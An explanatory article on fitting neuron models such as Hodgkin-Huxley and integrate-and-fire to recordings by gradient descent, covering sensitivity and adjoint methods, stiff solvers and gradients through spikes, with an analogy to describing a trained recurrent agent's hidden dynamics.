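# Gradient-based fitting of neuron models as a template for checking the internal dynamics of trained agents

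## Neuron models, recordings and trained agents

A neuron model is a set of equations for how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes over time, usually in response to an electric current. Neuroscientists use these models to explain how neurons produce action potentials, or spikes, which are millisecond-long voltage pulses that neurons use to signal to one another. The equations contain constants that vary from cell to cell. Fitting a model means choosing those constants so that the simulated activity matches a recording. Researchers increasingly do this by gradient descent, the method also used to train artificial neural networks.

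Like a neuron, an agent (a trained network that acts in an environment) carries internal quantities from one moment to the next, and those quantities affect what it does. A researcher can propose a small set of equations that might describe them and compare the equations with measurements, as neuroscientists do with cells. It is less clear whether this comparison can show how the agent works. Neuroscience can offer guidance because neuroscientists have been fitting equations to cells for more than seventy years and know something about how little a good fit can prove.

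### The Hodgkin-Huxley model

A cell membrane is a thin insulator with salty fluid on both sides, so it stores charge like a capacitor. It also lets some charge through. Ions cross it by way of channels, proteins that open and close and that mostly admit one kind of ion each. The standard model of this traffic comes from the giant axon of the squid, an unusually thick nerve fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, split the ionic current there into a sodium part, a potassium part and a small leak. Their voltage equation for one compartment, a patch of membrane with the same voltage throughout, looks like this in the sign convention of EPFL's *Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, a chapter from Gerstner and Kistler's 2002 textbook:

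C dV/dt = I(t) − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

The left side is the current that charges the membrane, with C the capacitance and V the voltage. I(t) is the current that an experimenter injects. Each remaining term is a conductance multiplied by a driving force. E_Na, E_K and E_L are reversal potentials, the voltages at which the net flow of that current stops: about +50 mV for sodium and −77 mV for potassium, in a cell that rests near −65 mV. The constants g_Na and g_K are maximal conductances, which the membrane would reach with every channel of that kind open. Usually most are shut, and the gating variables m, h and n, each a number between 0 and 1, give the fraction of gates in the open position. Sodium has a fast gate m and a slower gate h that shuts the channel again. Potassium has only n. All three follow the same kind of equation:

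dm/dt = α_m(V) (1 − m) − β_m(V) m

dh/dt = α_h(V) (1 − h) − β_h(V) h

dn/dt = α_n(V) (1 − n) − β_n(V) n

Closed gates open at rate α and open gates close at rate β, both of which depend on the voltage. At a fixed voltage, n settles towards n∞ = α_n/(α_n + β_n) with time constant τ_n = 1/(α_n + β_n). For the squid axon, Hodgkin and Huxley's potassium rates are α_n = 0.01(10 − v)/(exp((10 − v)/10) − 1) and β_n = 0.125 exp(−v/80) per millisecond, where v is the voltage in millivolts above rest. Their paper defines voltage with the opposite sign, so the signs in its formulas differ. At rest these formulas give n ≈ 0.32 and n⁴ ≈ 0.01, so about one percent of the membrane's maximal potassium conductance is available.

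In the equations, a spike begins when injected current raises V, which opens the m gates. Sodium flows in and raises V further, opening more m gates. The h gates then shut the sodium channels while n rises and lets potassium out, and the voltage drops below its resting value before recovering. In the textbook's simulation, a one-millisecond pulse of 7.0 microamperes per square centimetre triggers a spike of about 100 mV, while a pulse of 6.9 leaves the voltage within 10 mV of rest. Strictly, the transition is smooth, since a finely tuned pulse between those two strengths produces an intermediate response.

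The model has four state variables, V, m, h and n. A state variable is a quantity that the model carries from one moment to the next. The current values of these four variables and the injected current from now on determine the model's later behavior through its equations. Parameters are the constants: the capacitance, conductances, reversal potentials and numbers inside the rate formulas. An observable is a quantity the experimenter can measure, and there are usually fewer observables than state variables. The difference is larger in more realistic models. Moye and Diekman (2018), in *Data Assimilation Methods for Neuronal State and Parameter Estimation*, mention a model of one type of zebra finch neuron with 9 ionic currents, 12 state variables and 72 parameters.

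### The leaky integrate-and-fire model

Many purposes do not call for that much detail. The leaky integrate-and-fire model goes back to Louis Lapicque in 1907, when, according to notes from NYU (2000), nobody yet knew anything specific about the biophysics of excitable membranes. It has a single state variable:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t)

When V reaches the threshold ϑ, the model registers a spike and V jumps to V_reset, a value below ϑ.

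Here R is the membrane resistance and τ = RC is the membrane time constant, ten to a few tens of milliseconds. Without input, V decays exponentially to V_rest. Under a constant current I₀, V approaches V_rest + R I₀, so the model fires at regular intervals if that value is above the threshold and stays silent if it is below.

The model leaves out the channels and therefore the shape of the spike. EPFL's *Integrate-And-Fire Models* justifies this by arguing that a given neuron's spikes all look roughly alike, so any information must lie in whether and when they occur. The model also lacks memory, which is a more damaging omission. V always restarts from the same value, so nothing that happened before the last spike affects what happens after it. Real neurons given a steady current often fire more slowly over time, which neuroscientists call adaptation, and spikes from one or even ten seconds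 earlier can still lower the firing rate. Naud and Gerstner conclude in *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models* that the leaky model needs some process for adaptation to describe experiments on real cells.

### What an electrode shows

In a current clamp, the experimenter injects a chosen current and records the voltage. The cell is free to spike, and the recording resembles how the cell would respond to that input in a living animal. But the recording measures only one of the four Hodgkin-Huxley state variables, the voltage V. It does not measure the three gating variables or the separate sodium and potassium currents.

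In a voltage clamp, the experimenter sets the voltage instead. One electrode measures the voltage, and a feedback amplifier injects current through another to hold it at the target. The textbook chapter *The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the action potential* explains that at constant voltage dV/dt is zero, so no current goes into charging the membrane and the injected current equals the total current through the channels. A voltage clamp therefore measures the channel current directly, which a current clamp does not, but it prevents the cell from spiking.

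The measured current is still a sum. To separate its parts, Hodgkin and Huxley replaced some of the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, which does not cross the membrane, and calculated the sodium current from the difference between recordings made with and without the replacement. Experimenters now more often block channels with drugs. Neither method shows the gates themselves, so researchers infer them from how a current rises and falls.

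### From measured gates to fitted traces

In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley inferred their model piece by piece. When V is held fixed, α_n and β_n are constants and n follows a simple exponential. They stepped the voltage of one axon to twelve levels, converted the potassium currents into conductances and fitted a curve to each. The conductance rose with a delay after a step up but fell without one after the step back. An exponential raised to the fourth power behaves this way, so they used n⁴. For a step of 100 mV, the conductance settled at 20.0 millisiemens per square centimetre, against an assumed maximum of 24.3. The fourth root of 20.0/24.3 gives n∞ = 0.95. The best curve had τ_n = 1.1 ms, so α_n = n∞/τ_n = 0.87 and β_n = (1 − n∞)/τ_n = 0.04 per millisecond. They repeated this at each voltage, pooled the results from several axons and chose smooth formulas for α_n and β_n that ran through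 the points.

They solved the whole system only after that, working by hand, to see whether it would fire. The model produced a spike with roughly the right shape, size and conduction speed, though they had adjusted nothing to make it do so. The computed threshold was about 6 mV above rest, and the measured one was about 8 mV. The worst discrepancy was that the model exchanged too much potassium per spike, which they could not explain satisfactorily.

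This programme needs a separate experiment for each current, but Moye and Diekman point out that many datasets contain only current-clamp recordings. A modern fit therefore often starts from a whole voltage trace and estimates all the parameters at once. According to *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026), single-neuron models are usually fitted to voltage recorded from inside the cell, even though many combinations of conductances can produce similar voltages. The older approach is still used. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a procedure that uses gradients to fit the gates to voltage-clamp data and the voltage to current-clamp data.

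Gradient descent improves a guess in small steps. It uses a loss, a number that measures the mismatch between model and data, and the derivative of that loss with respect to each parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as the parameter increases. The algorithm moves every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. For example, suppose a steady current of 0.1 nanoamperes raises a cell's voltage by 10 mV, and only the resistance R is unknown. A first guess of 60 megaohms predicts a rise of 6 mV. With the squared error as loss, the derivative is 2 × 0.1 × (6 − 10) = −0.8, so R should increase. With a step size of 25, R moves to 80, then 90, then 95, approaching the correct value of 100. The method is the same with dozens of parameters, but the derivatives are harder to compute because each parameter affects the voltage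 through thousands of successive time steps. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) built *Jaxley*, a differentiable simulator, which computes those derivatives along with the voltage. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best parameters, because it can stall wherever every small step increases the loss.

### An agent with a hidden state

Gradient descent works the same way whether the loss comes from a recording or a task. *Jaxley* uses it both to fit models to recordings and to train a recurrent network on working-memory tasks. The loss measures distance from the recording in a fit and failure at the task in training, where no one has specified what the network's internal dynamics should look like.

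A small example will do for an agent. At each time step it receives one number x, a noisy hint that is positive if a target is probably on the right and negative if it is probably on the left. It may wait for another hint, or choose left or right. The agent is a recurrent network of 64 units, so called because the activity of the units at one step feeds back into the next. The list of their 64 activations, z, is the hidden state, and the network updates it by the rule

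z_t = tanh(W z_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

where W, U and b are tables of weights and tanh squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. A second set of weights turns z_t into three scores, one for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights, 4,419 of them in all, until the agent usually finds the target.

The vocabulary of neuron models also applies to trained agents. The hidden state z corresponds to V, m, h and n, the weights are the parameters, and the actions are what an outside observer sees, as spikes are for a neuron. A researcher with access to the network can read all 64 activations at every step, without noise, and can replay the same input as often as they like, which no one can do with the gates of a living cell. But Hodgkin and Huxley knew that they were looking at sodium and potassium, while a researcher isn't told what unit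 17 of a trained network represents, and knowing every weight in its update rule explains very little.

A researcher would like something shorter. Perhaps the agent keeps a running total of the hints, e_t = λ e_{t−1} + x_t with λ a little below 1, and chooses right once e rises above some threshold and left once it falls below the opposite threshold. This is close to the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, but in discrete steps and with a second threshold. Such a proposal is a mechanistic description if it gives its variables, how they update, how they produce the action, and how to compute them from the hidden state, for instance as a specific weighted sum of the 64 activations.

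### Reproducing behaviour and describing mechanism

A model can give the same output as a system for the same input without describing how the system produces it. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that equations of a very different form from theirs would probably have predicted the axon's behaviour equally well, and that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. They claimed only that fairly simple changes in permeability, driven by voltage, are sufficient to explain the phenomena.

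Hodgkin and Huxley's original hypothesis matched one set of measurements, but another ruled it out. They had proposed that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier molecule. The current-voltage relation they calculated from this agreed reasonably well with measurements taken 0.2 milliseconds after a voltage step. But once they knew how slowly the sodium current builds up, the hypothesis required a large outward current before the sodium current, and the recordings showed no sign of one.

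The exponent in n⁴ equals the number of subunits that biologists later found in the potassium channel, but this match does not show that the fit revealed the channel's structure. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the field, stresses that Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 description was purely mathematical and never mentioned ion channels. Hodgkin and Huxley also remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have matched the initial delay better, and that they kept the fourth because the improvement was not worth the added complication. If they had pursued the best fit, anyone who read the exponent as a count of subunits could have got the wrong number.

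Sometimes two mechanisms that give the same output can be distinguished by measuring something else. Naud and Gerstner compare two ways of adding adaptation to an integrate-and-fire neuron. In one, each spike triggers a current that lowers the voltage; in the other, each spike raises the threshold. With suitable parameters, the two models fire at the same times, but their voltage traces differ visibly.

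Someone who needs only a cell's spike times under familiar inputs can use whichever model is easier to fit. The choice matters when conditions change. For example, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations can predict the effect of a drug that blocks sodium channels, since one can set g_Na to zero, but the integrate-and-fire equation has no corresponding term to change.

The agent in the example raises the same difficulty. Instead of using a running total, it might choose right once it has received three positive hints in a row. On a trial with three moderately positive hints, both accounts can predict the same choice at the same moment. Their predictions can differ after a single very large hint, which could push the total past its threshold but would not satisfy the rival rule, so test trials without large hints will never show the difference. The hidden state helps here because a researcher can check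 whether some weighted sum of the activations follows e from step to step. Even a perfect match would leave a doubt, since the network might keep the total but choose on some other basis.

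## Computing gradients through a simulated neuron

To fit a neuron model by gradient descent, a researcher converts its differential equations into an update rule for short time steps, applies the rule over the length of the recording, and differentiates the result with respect to the model's parameters. Neuroscientists have simulated neurons for decades, but differentiating the simulations is newer. Differentiation mostly requires carefully tracking how each step depends on the parameters and earlier steps, but it is harder when the model contains all-or-nothing spikes.

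### A leaky membrane by hand

The cell in the earlier example had a resistance of 100 megaohms, which is the same as a leak conductance g of 10 nanosiemens (nS). Measure its voltage V from rest, and suppose that it never spikes. Then

C dV/dt = I − gV

With a leak conductance g of 10 nS, a steady current I of 0.1 nA brings the voltage to I/g = 10 mV. The derivative of I/g with respect to g is −I/g², or −1 mV per nS at this leak. If the recorded voltage settles at 8 mV, the leak should therefore increase by about 2 nS. A leak of 12 nS gives 8.33 mV, because the effect of g weakens as g grows. A second correction, using the derivative at 12 nS, gives 12.48 nS, and the exact answer is 12.5 nS.

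The Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no such formula for the voltage, so a simulator advances them in small steps. The simplest rule, forward Euler, assumes that the voltage keeps its present rate of change for a short time Δt:

V_{k+1} = V_k + (Δt/C)(I − gV_k)

With a capacitance of 200 picofarads (a time constant of 20 ms) and steps of 1 ms, the voltage rises from 0 to 0.5 mV, then to 0.975 mV, and continues towards 10 mV.

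### Carrying derivatives forward

The method of finite differences estimates a derivative by running the simulation twice, with slightly different values of g, and dividing the change in the result by the change in g. It needs an extra simulation for every parameter. The size of the change is also hard to choose, because a large change introduces error from curvature and a tiny one amplifies rounding error. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on a simple oscillator in which the error was smallest for a change of about one millionth. The approximation errors of a numerical solver made the estimate less accurate.

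It is better to differentiate the step rule itself. Write s_k for the derivative of V_k with respect to g. Then

s_{k+1} = (1 − gΔt/C) s_k − (Δt/C) V_k

The s_k term carries the existing difference forward, shrinking it by 5 percent at each step. The V_k term adds the direct effect of a larger leak during that step. Since the starting voltage does not depend on g, s starts at zero, and it settles at the expected −1 mV per nS. After 20 ms, however, s has covered only 26 percent of the way to its final value, while the voltage has covered 64 percent, so a recording that stops there constrains the leak much less than the voltage it reaches would suggest.

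The same step works for any model. If u is the list of state variables, θ a parameter and du/dt = f(u, θ), then the sensitivity s = ∂u/∂θ obeys

ds/dt = (∂f/∂u) s + ∂f/∂θ

These are the forward sensitivity equations, and one solves them alongside the model. In the Hodgkin-Huxley model each parameter adds four of them, one for each state variable. For the maximal sodium conductance g_Na, write S_V, S_m, S_h and S_n for the sensitivities of the voltage and the three gates, and G for the total conductance g_Na m³h + g_K n⁴ + g_L. The voltage sensitivity follows

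C dS_V/dt = −m³h (V − E_Na) − G S_V − g_Na (V − E_Na)(3m²h S_m + m³ S_h) − 4 g_K n³ (V − E_K) S_n

The first term is the extra sodium current through the gates that are already open. The second pulls any voltage difference back towards zero, as the leak did above. The remaining terms arise because a change in voltage moves the gates, which changes the current. Automatic differentiation software produces such expressions by applying the chain rule to every elementary operation in a program, so no one needs to derive them by hand.

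In *Gradient Diffusion*, Landsmeer, Negrello and colleagues (2024) used these equations to get gradients from simulators that were not built to compute them. Two established simulators, NEURON and Arbor, let users define new ion channels with their own state variables, so the sensitivities of the gates can be added as extra state variables. The voltage sensitivity was harder to add because in a branched cell it spreads between compartments, as the voltage itself does, and the simulators do not let ordinary channel variables diffuse. Arbor does let ions diffuse, so the team gave each parameter a fictitious ion whose concentration equals ∂V/∂θ.

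They tested this on a model of a neuron from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, with a reconstructed shape and 17 parameters. Adding the gradient model roughly doubled the running time, and each further parameter added little more. Gradient descent matched a target oscillation about ten times faster than CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary search. The target was a sine wave chosen by the team, so the result is evidence about speed but not about real cells. The method omits the derivatives of spikes sent between neurons and of reversal potentials that shift with ion concentrations.

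Because the sensitivities are available while the simulation runs, Landsmeer and colleagues could also adjust parameters during the run, for instance to hold a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron at a chosen firing rate. They had to make old gradient information fade, because otherwise the accumulated gradient still reflected earlier parameter values and the adjustment became unstable.

### Working backwards from the loss

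Forward sensitivities take a lot of computation when there are many parameters. A model with n state variables and p parameters needs np sensitivities at every step. Wunderlich and Pehle (2020) point out in *Event-Based Backpropagation can compute Exact Gradients for Spiking Neural Networks* that a recurrent network of N neurons with N² connection weights needs N³. Even the small agent described earlier, with 64 units and 4,224 weights that affect its hidden state, would need 270,336.

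Most of that work is unnecessary, because fitting requires the derivative of only one number, the loss. Suppose the step rule is u_{k+1} = F(u_k, θ) and the loss is a sum of terms ℓ_k(u_k), one for each time step up to the last step N. Let a_k be the derivative of the whole loss with respect to the state at step k, including everything that state affects later. At the last step a_N is simply ∂ℓ_N/∂u_N. Before that,

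a_k = ∂ℓ_k/∂u_k + (∂F/∂u_k)ᵀ a_{k+1}

and the gradient is

dL/dθ = Σ (∂F/∂θ)ᵀ a_{k+1}

where the sum runs over all steps. This is backpropagation through time, the usual way to train recurrent networks. Mathematicians call a_k the adjoint variable and the procedure the adjoint method. There are n adjoint variables per step however many parameters the model has.

For the leaky membrane, the forward and backward calculations give the same gradient. If the loss is (V_N − 8)², taken long after the voltage has reached 10 mV, then a_N = 2 × (10 − 8) = 4, and each step backwards multiplies a by 0.95. Each step also adds −(Δt/C) V_k a_{k+1} to the gradient, which is −0.05 a_{k+1} when V is 10. The sum is −0.05 × 4 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = −4. The forward calculation gives 2 × (10 − 8) × (−1) = −4.

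One can also derive an adjoint equation in continuous time and discretise it afterwards:

da/dt = −(∂f/∂u)ᵀ a − (∂ℓ/∂u)ᵀ, with a = 0 at the end of the recording

The two versions converge on the same gradient as the solver becomes more accurate, but they usually differ a little at any finite step size. The continuous version's backward run needs the neuron's state at every moment. To save memory, some programs recompute that state by solving the neuron's equations backwards from the final state. For a leaky membrane, this turns exponential decay into exponential growth. With a 20 ms time constant, an error of one microvolt in the final state grows to 22 mV after 200 ms of backward simulation. Sapienza and colleagues therefore rate the stability of this shortcut as poor.

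*Jaxley* differentiates the discretised equations by backpropagation. Its simulations agree with NEURON's to within a millisecond and a millivolt, and on a graphics processor it runs large models, or many copies of small ones, about a hundred times faster. Computing a gradient took between 3 and 20 times as long as the simulation alone, depending on the hardware, the number of simulations, their length and the loss. The largest test was a network of 2,000 neurons with detailed shapes and a million synapses. Simulating 200 ms of activity took 21 seconds, and computing the gradient for all 3.2 million membrane and synaptic conductances took 144 seconds. Finite differences would need 3.2 million simulations of 21 seconds each, or more than two years. This somewhat overstates the practical advantage of backpropagation, since few people would attempt such a fit by finite differences, but the time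 required explains why no one had done so.

Jones and Kording (2024), in *Efficient optimization of ODE neuron models using gradient descent*, give a more general reason to want gradients. Near the best fit, the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl in W dimensions, where W is the number of parameters, and locating its bottom takes W(W + 3)/2 numbers. A simulation without derivatives gives one number, the loss, while a gradient gives W. Their test model, a cortical neuron with 184 compartments and a sodium and a potassium conductance in each, has 368 parameters, so locating the bottom would take 68,264 losses but only about 186 gradients. This argument is about scaling and does not predict running times, because a search can improve a fit without mapping the whole bowl. In *Jaxley*'s fits to recorded cells, which had 25 free parameters, a genetic algorithm did about as well as gradient descent.

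For the smallest models, forward methods are a better choice than backpropagation, and they don't need to store the simulation's earlier states. Sapienza and colleagues recommend them when there are fewer than about 50 state variables and parameters in total, though this cutoff has moved as software has improved. *A Comparison of Automatic Differentiation and Continuous Sensitivity Analysis* (2018) also found a strong advantage for applying forward automatic differentiation directly to the solver. A one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model with a dozen unknown constants is well under the cutoff.

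### Fast gates, long recordings

The forward Euler rule multiplies the voltage's distance from its final value by 1 − Δt/τ at each step. With τ = 20 ms and Δt = 1 ms, this factor is 0.95 and the simulated voltage settles correctly. With τ = 0.1 ms and Δt = 0.25 ms, the factor is −1.5, so the simulated voltage overshoots its final value by more at each step, while the true voltage decays towards it. Equations are called stiff when their fastest process requires tiny steps even after that process has settled. Neuron models are stiff because sodium gates can open in a fraction of a millisecond while other processes take hundreds of times longer, and because current quickly evens out the voltage between neighbouring compartments.

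The remedy is to use the rate of change at the end of the step in place of the rate at its start. For the leaky membrane this gives

V_{k+1} = (V_k + IΔt/C) / (1 + gΔt/C)

and the multiplier in the stiff example becomes 1/3.5, or 0.29, so the voltage settles. This implicit Euler rule is stable for a decaying process whatever the step size, though large steps still blur fast events. *Jaxley* uses it for the voltage. For the gates it uses exponential Euler, which treats the voltage as constant during a step and then applies the exact solution: n_{k+1} = n∞ + (n_k − n∞) exp(−Δt/τ_n).

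In a cell with many compartments, the new voltage of each compartment depends on the new voltages of its neighbours, so every implicit step requires solving a system of linear equations. The backward pass solves the same system with its matrix transposed, which takes about as much computation. For stiff models solved with a general-purpose stiff solver, Sapienza and colleagues estimate that computation scales on the order of n³p³ for forward sensitivities and n³ + p for the better adjoint methods. Solvers that choose their own step size may control the error in the voltage but not in its derivative, and automatic differentiation then returns a wrong gradient without any warning. Rounding is a lesser worry, though *BrainFuse* (2026), which also uses exponential Euler for ion channels, notes that the single-precision arithmetic common on graphics processors causes more error when a computation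 runs forwards and then backwards.

Memory is often the tighter limit. The backward pass needs the state at every step, and *Jaxley*'s large network has 3.92 million state variables and runs for 8,000 steps. At four bytes per number, that takes about 125 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results inside each step. Checkpointing reduces this by saving only some of the states and recomputing the rest. If a program saves 90 states spaced 89 steps apart, it can start from the last one, recompute the final stretch, backpropagate through it, discard it and move to the stretch before. It then holds fewer than 200 states at any time, but does roughly one extra simulation's worth of computation. *Jaxley* nests this procedure in several levels. *Optimal Checkpointing for Adjoint Multistage Time-Stepping Schemes* (2021) chooses which states to save so as to minimise recomputation for a given amount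 of storage, and observes that many programs use worse schedules because the best ones are difficult to implement.

Checkpointing does not stop gradients from shrinking or growing over time. In the leaky membrane, a change in V loses 5 percent at every step. After 100 steps 0.6 percent of it is left, and after 1,000 steps practically nothing, so the voltage at the end of a one-second recording contains almost no information about the voltage at the start. This shrinkage, called the vanishing gradient problem, does not prevent fitting g, because the leak acts at every step, including the most recent ones. But it makes fitting difficult when a brief early event matters much later, as in a memory task.

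Gradients can also explode. A sensitivity grows as nearby states move apart, and in a chaotic system it grows exponentially, at a rate given by the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in such systems. *Jaxley* reports this exponent for a network of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which became chaotic as its synapses were strengthened. In that regime, averaging the loss over a longer recording does not correct the gradient, because the computed derivative of the average grows exponentially with the length of the run instead of approaching the true one.

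A common response is to truncate the gradient. In a model of a cell in the mouse retina, the *Jaxley* team stopped the gradient every 50 ms, so that errors could not propagate further back than that. Truncation keeps the gradient manageable but biases it by leaving out the effects a parameter has through processes slower than the truncation window. It is not always necessary, as the team trained another network to add up evidence for 500 ms, or 20,000 steps, without it. They still describe tasks much longer than a second as a challenge, and much behaviour takes longer than that.

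### The derivative of a spike time

The Hodgkin-Huxley equations are smooth, so their gradient exists even during a spike, though it can be very large. In the textbook simulation described earlier, an extra 0.1 microamperes per square centimetre turned a small response into a full spike, an average slope of about 900 mV per microampere. The leaky integrate-and-fire model has a discontinuity in place of this steep slope.

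Take a time constant τ of 20 ms and a threshold ϑ of 15 mV above rest. Let D = RI be the steady drive, the voltage that the neuron would reach if it could not fire. Starting from rest, V(t) = D(1 − exp(−t/τ)), and the neuron fires when V reaches ϑ, at

t* = τ ln(D/(D − ϑ))

The neuron spikes at 27.7 ms with a drive of 20 mV, at about 100 ms with 15.1 mV, and never with 14.9 mV.

The derivative of the spike time does not require a formula for t*. At the spike, V(t*, θ) = ϑ whatever the parameter θ is. Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives

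dt*/dθ = −(∂V/∂θ) / (dV/dt)

with everything evaluated just before the spike. A parameter change that lifts the voltage makes the crossing earlier, and the slower the voltage is rising, the larger the shift. At a drive of 20 mV the voltage crosses the threshold at 0.25 mV per ms and ∂V/∂D is 0.75, so another millivolt of drive brings the spike forward at a rate of 3 ms per mV. At 15.1 mV the crossing speed is only 0.005 mV per ms, and the rate is almost 200 ms per mV. As D approaches 15 the derivative has no limit. Below 15 there is no spike time to differentiate.

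With a steady drive, the spike drifts later and later before it is lost, but a transient input can remove a spike from the middle of a recording. If the voltage rises to a rounded peak just above threshold and then falls, the neuron fires shortly before the peak. As the peak gets lower, the spike moves towards it faster and faster, then vanishes when the peak no longer reaches threshold. Every later spike may also change, because the reset after the lost spike no longer happens.

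The reset also changes the sensitivity, ∂V/∂D. At a drive of 20 mV, a slightly stronger drive makes the neuron fire and reset earlier, by 3 ms per extra millivolt. Just after the reset V rises at 1 mV per ms, so ∂V/∂D is 3, up from 0.75 just before the spike. In general, a reset to a fixed voltage multiplies the sensitivity by the ratio of the voltage's speed just after the spike to its speed just before. A program that sets both V and ∂V/∂D to zero at the reset gets the wrong gradient for everything that follows.

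### Surrogate gradients, exact gradients and likelihoods

On a fixed time grid, most programs represent a spike as a step function that is 0 below threshold and 1 above it. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Backpropagation multiplies by that derivative, so a neuron just below threshold passes back a gradient of zero, the same as a neuron at rest. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) calls this the dead neuron problem.

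Surrogate gradients are the most popular way to compute gradients through a neuron's hard threshold. The simulation keeps the threshold, but the backward pass replaces the derivative of the step with a smooth bump, such as 1/(1 + k|V − ϑ|)². With k at 1 per mV and a threshold of 15 mV, a neuron at 14.9 mV gets a factor of 0.83 and one at 10 mV gets 0.03, so a neuron that nearly fired receives a strong signal. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) distinguishes this method from replacing the whole network with a smooth one and following that network's true gradient.

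The surrogate gradient, however, is not the gradient of any loss the researcher has written down. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) analyses how the chosen slope changes the size of the gradient and turns it away from the true direction, increasingly so in deeper networks. A silent neuron's input weights receive a nonzero gradient, but the gradient for its output weights is still zero because they multiply spikes that never occurred.

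Wunderlich and Pehle derived the exact gradient for networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Their algorithm, EventProp, runs the network forwards and stores the time of each spike, along with the synaptic current of the neuron that fired. It then solves the adjoint equations backwards. At each stored spike, the adjoint variables jump by an amount that follows from the derivative of the spike time. If the loss depends only on spike times, memory grows with the number of spikes, not the number of time steps. On a pair of connected neurons, the gradient matched finite differences to within one part in ten million. *Training event-based neural networks with exact gradients via Differentiable ODE Solving* (2026) presents a framework that removes most of the algebra. The user writes down a neuron's equations, spike condition and reset, and the program differentiates them.

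An exact gradient describes only how existing spikes change. Wunderlich and Pehle acknowledge that it carries no information about the points where spikes appear or disappear, so following it can add a missing spike or remove an extra one only by accident. For example, a neuron with a drive of 14.9 mV is silent but would fire if the drive rose by 0.2 mV, and a loss based on spike times gives no useful gradient there. Clipping very large gradients prevents extreme steps near these points but does not add the missing information. A loss that includes the voltage below threshold works better because the voltage changes smoothly with the drive even when the neuron is silent.

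Likelihood fitting changes the model instead of the derivative. In an escape-rate model, the neuron fires at random, with a probability per unit time that rises smoothly with the voltage. It can fire before reaching the threshold or stay silent after crossing it, as *A theoretical connection between the noisy leaky integrate-and-fire and escape rate models* (2017) explains. A common choice for the rate is ρ(V) = ρ₀ exp((V − ϑ)/δ), where ρ₀ is the rate at threshold and δ sets how sharp the threshold is. The log-likelihood of recorded spikes at times t_i is then

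log P = Σ log ρ(V(t_i)) − ∫ ρ(V(t)) dt

The sum rewards a high voltage when the cell fired, and the integral penalises one when it did not. With δ = 1 mV, going from 14.9 to 15.1 mV raises the firing rate by 22 percent, so the abrupt jump is gone. The reset does not interfere with the gradient either, because the model resets at the recorded spike times, which do not depend on the parameters.

*Some inverse problems in biophysics* (2011) describes a fit of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with weak noise in which the log-likelihood is a concave function of the input currents and the couplings between cells. A search therefore cannot get stuck at an inferior local peak, and the curvature at the maximum gives error bars. Researchers also use maximum likelihood to fit generalised integrate-and-fire models, which add adaptation. Fitting is easy because the model gets the true spike history throughout,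 but a model that does well under those conditions may perform poorly once it has to reset at its own spikes.

Surrogate gradients and likelihood methods are closely related. Gygax and Zenke show in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) that, for a single neuron with escape noise, the surrogate derivative matches the derivative of the escape function. The shape of the surrogate derivative is therefore an assumption about the noise, which one could check against a real cell. The equivalence is not exact in networks with several layers, where the main argument for surrogates is that they work in practice.

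Likelihood fitting is usually the natural choice for spikes recorded from one cell. It becomes much harder when the model contains unrecorded neurons, because the likelihood then has to account for every spike train those neurons might have produced. Surrogate and exact gradients avoid this difficulty. Surrogates are better at getting silent neurons to fire, while exact gradients are better at adjusting the timing of existing spikes. The rule proposed for the agent, which chooses right once a running total passes a threshold, has the same discontinuity as a spiking neuron, and one can smooth it in the same way by letting the total set the probability of each choice.

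### Quadratic neurons

The cliff is partly the fault of the leaky model. The quadratic integrate-and-fire neuron follows, in rescaled units,

τ dV/dt = V² − V + I

Once V is large, the squared term drives the voltage to infinity in a finite time. That moment counts as the spike, and V restarts from minus infinity. The voltage always rises steeply just before a spike, so it cannot barely touch the threshold and fall back. An inhibitory input that arrives just before the spike barely delays it, whereas in the leaky model the same input can cancel it. Klos and Memmesheimer, in *Smooth Exact Gradient Descent Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), showed that spike times in such models change continuously with the parameters, so a spike can vanish only by moving past the end of the trial. They also continued the simulation in a simplified form after the trial, which gives every missing spike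 a provisional time that gradient descent can then move back into the trial.

Memmesheimer and Klos (2026) tested whether this helps in practice in *Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons exhibit less fragmented loss landscapes*. They used exact gradients to train networks of leaky and of quadratic neurons to recognise spoken digits in English and German. Each network had 128 hidden neurons and 20 output neurons, and the output neuron that fired first gave the answer. After thorough tuning of the training settings for both kinds, the quadratic networks reached 90.1 percent accuracy on test data and the leaky ones 79.2 percent, averaged over ten runs. The gap was smaller in larger networks, which reached 91.3 and 85.2 percent respectively.

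The best leaky networks were also fragile. Their two fastest output neurons fired only 3 ms apart on average, compared with 28 ms in the quadratic networks, so a little noise could have changed the answer. A leaky network with a similar separation of 29 ms reached only 50.8 percent accuracy.

Memmesheimer and Klos attribute the difference to the loss. In the leaky networks, the loss jumped wherever a small change in the weights swapped the order of an incoming and an outgoing spike, because a swap could create or destroy spikes. In the quadratic networks, the loss changed sharply at such points but remained continuous. They also found that when the gradient implied a training step should lower the loss, the step did so 90 percent of the time in the quadratic network and 75 percent in the best leaky one. These results fit their explanation but come from a single training run of each network.

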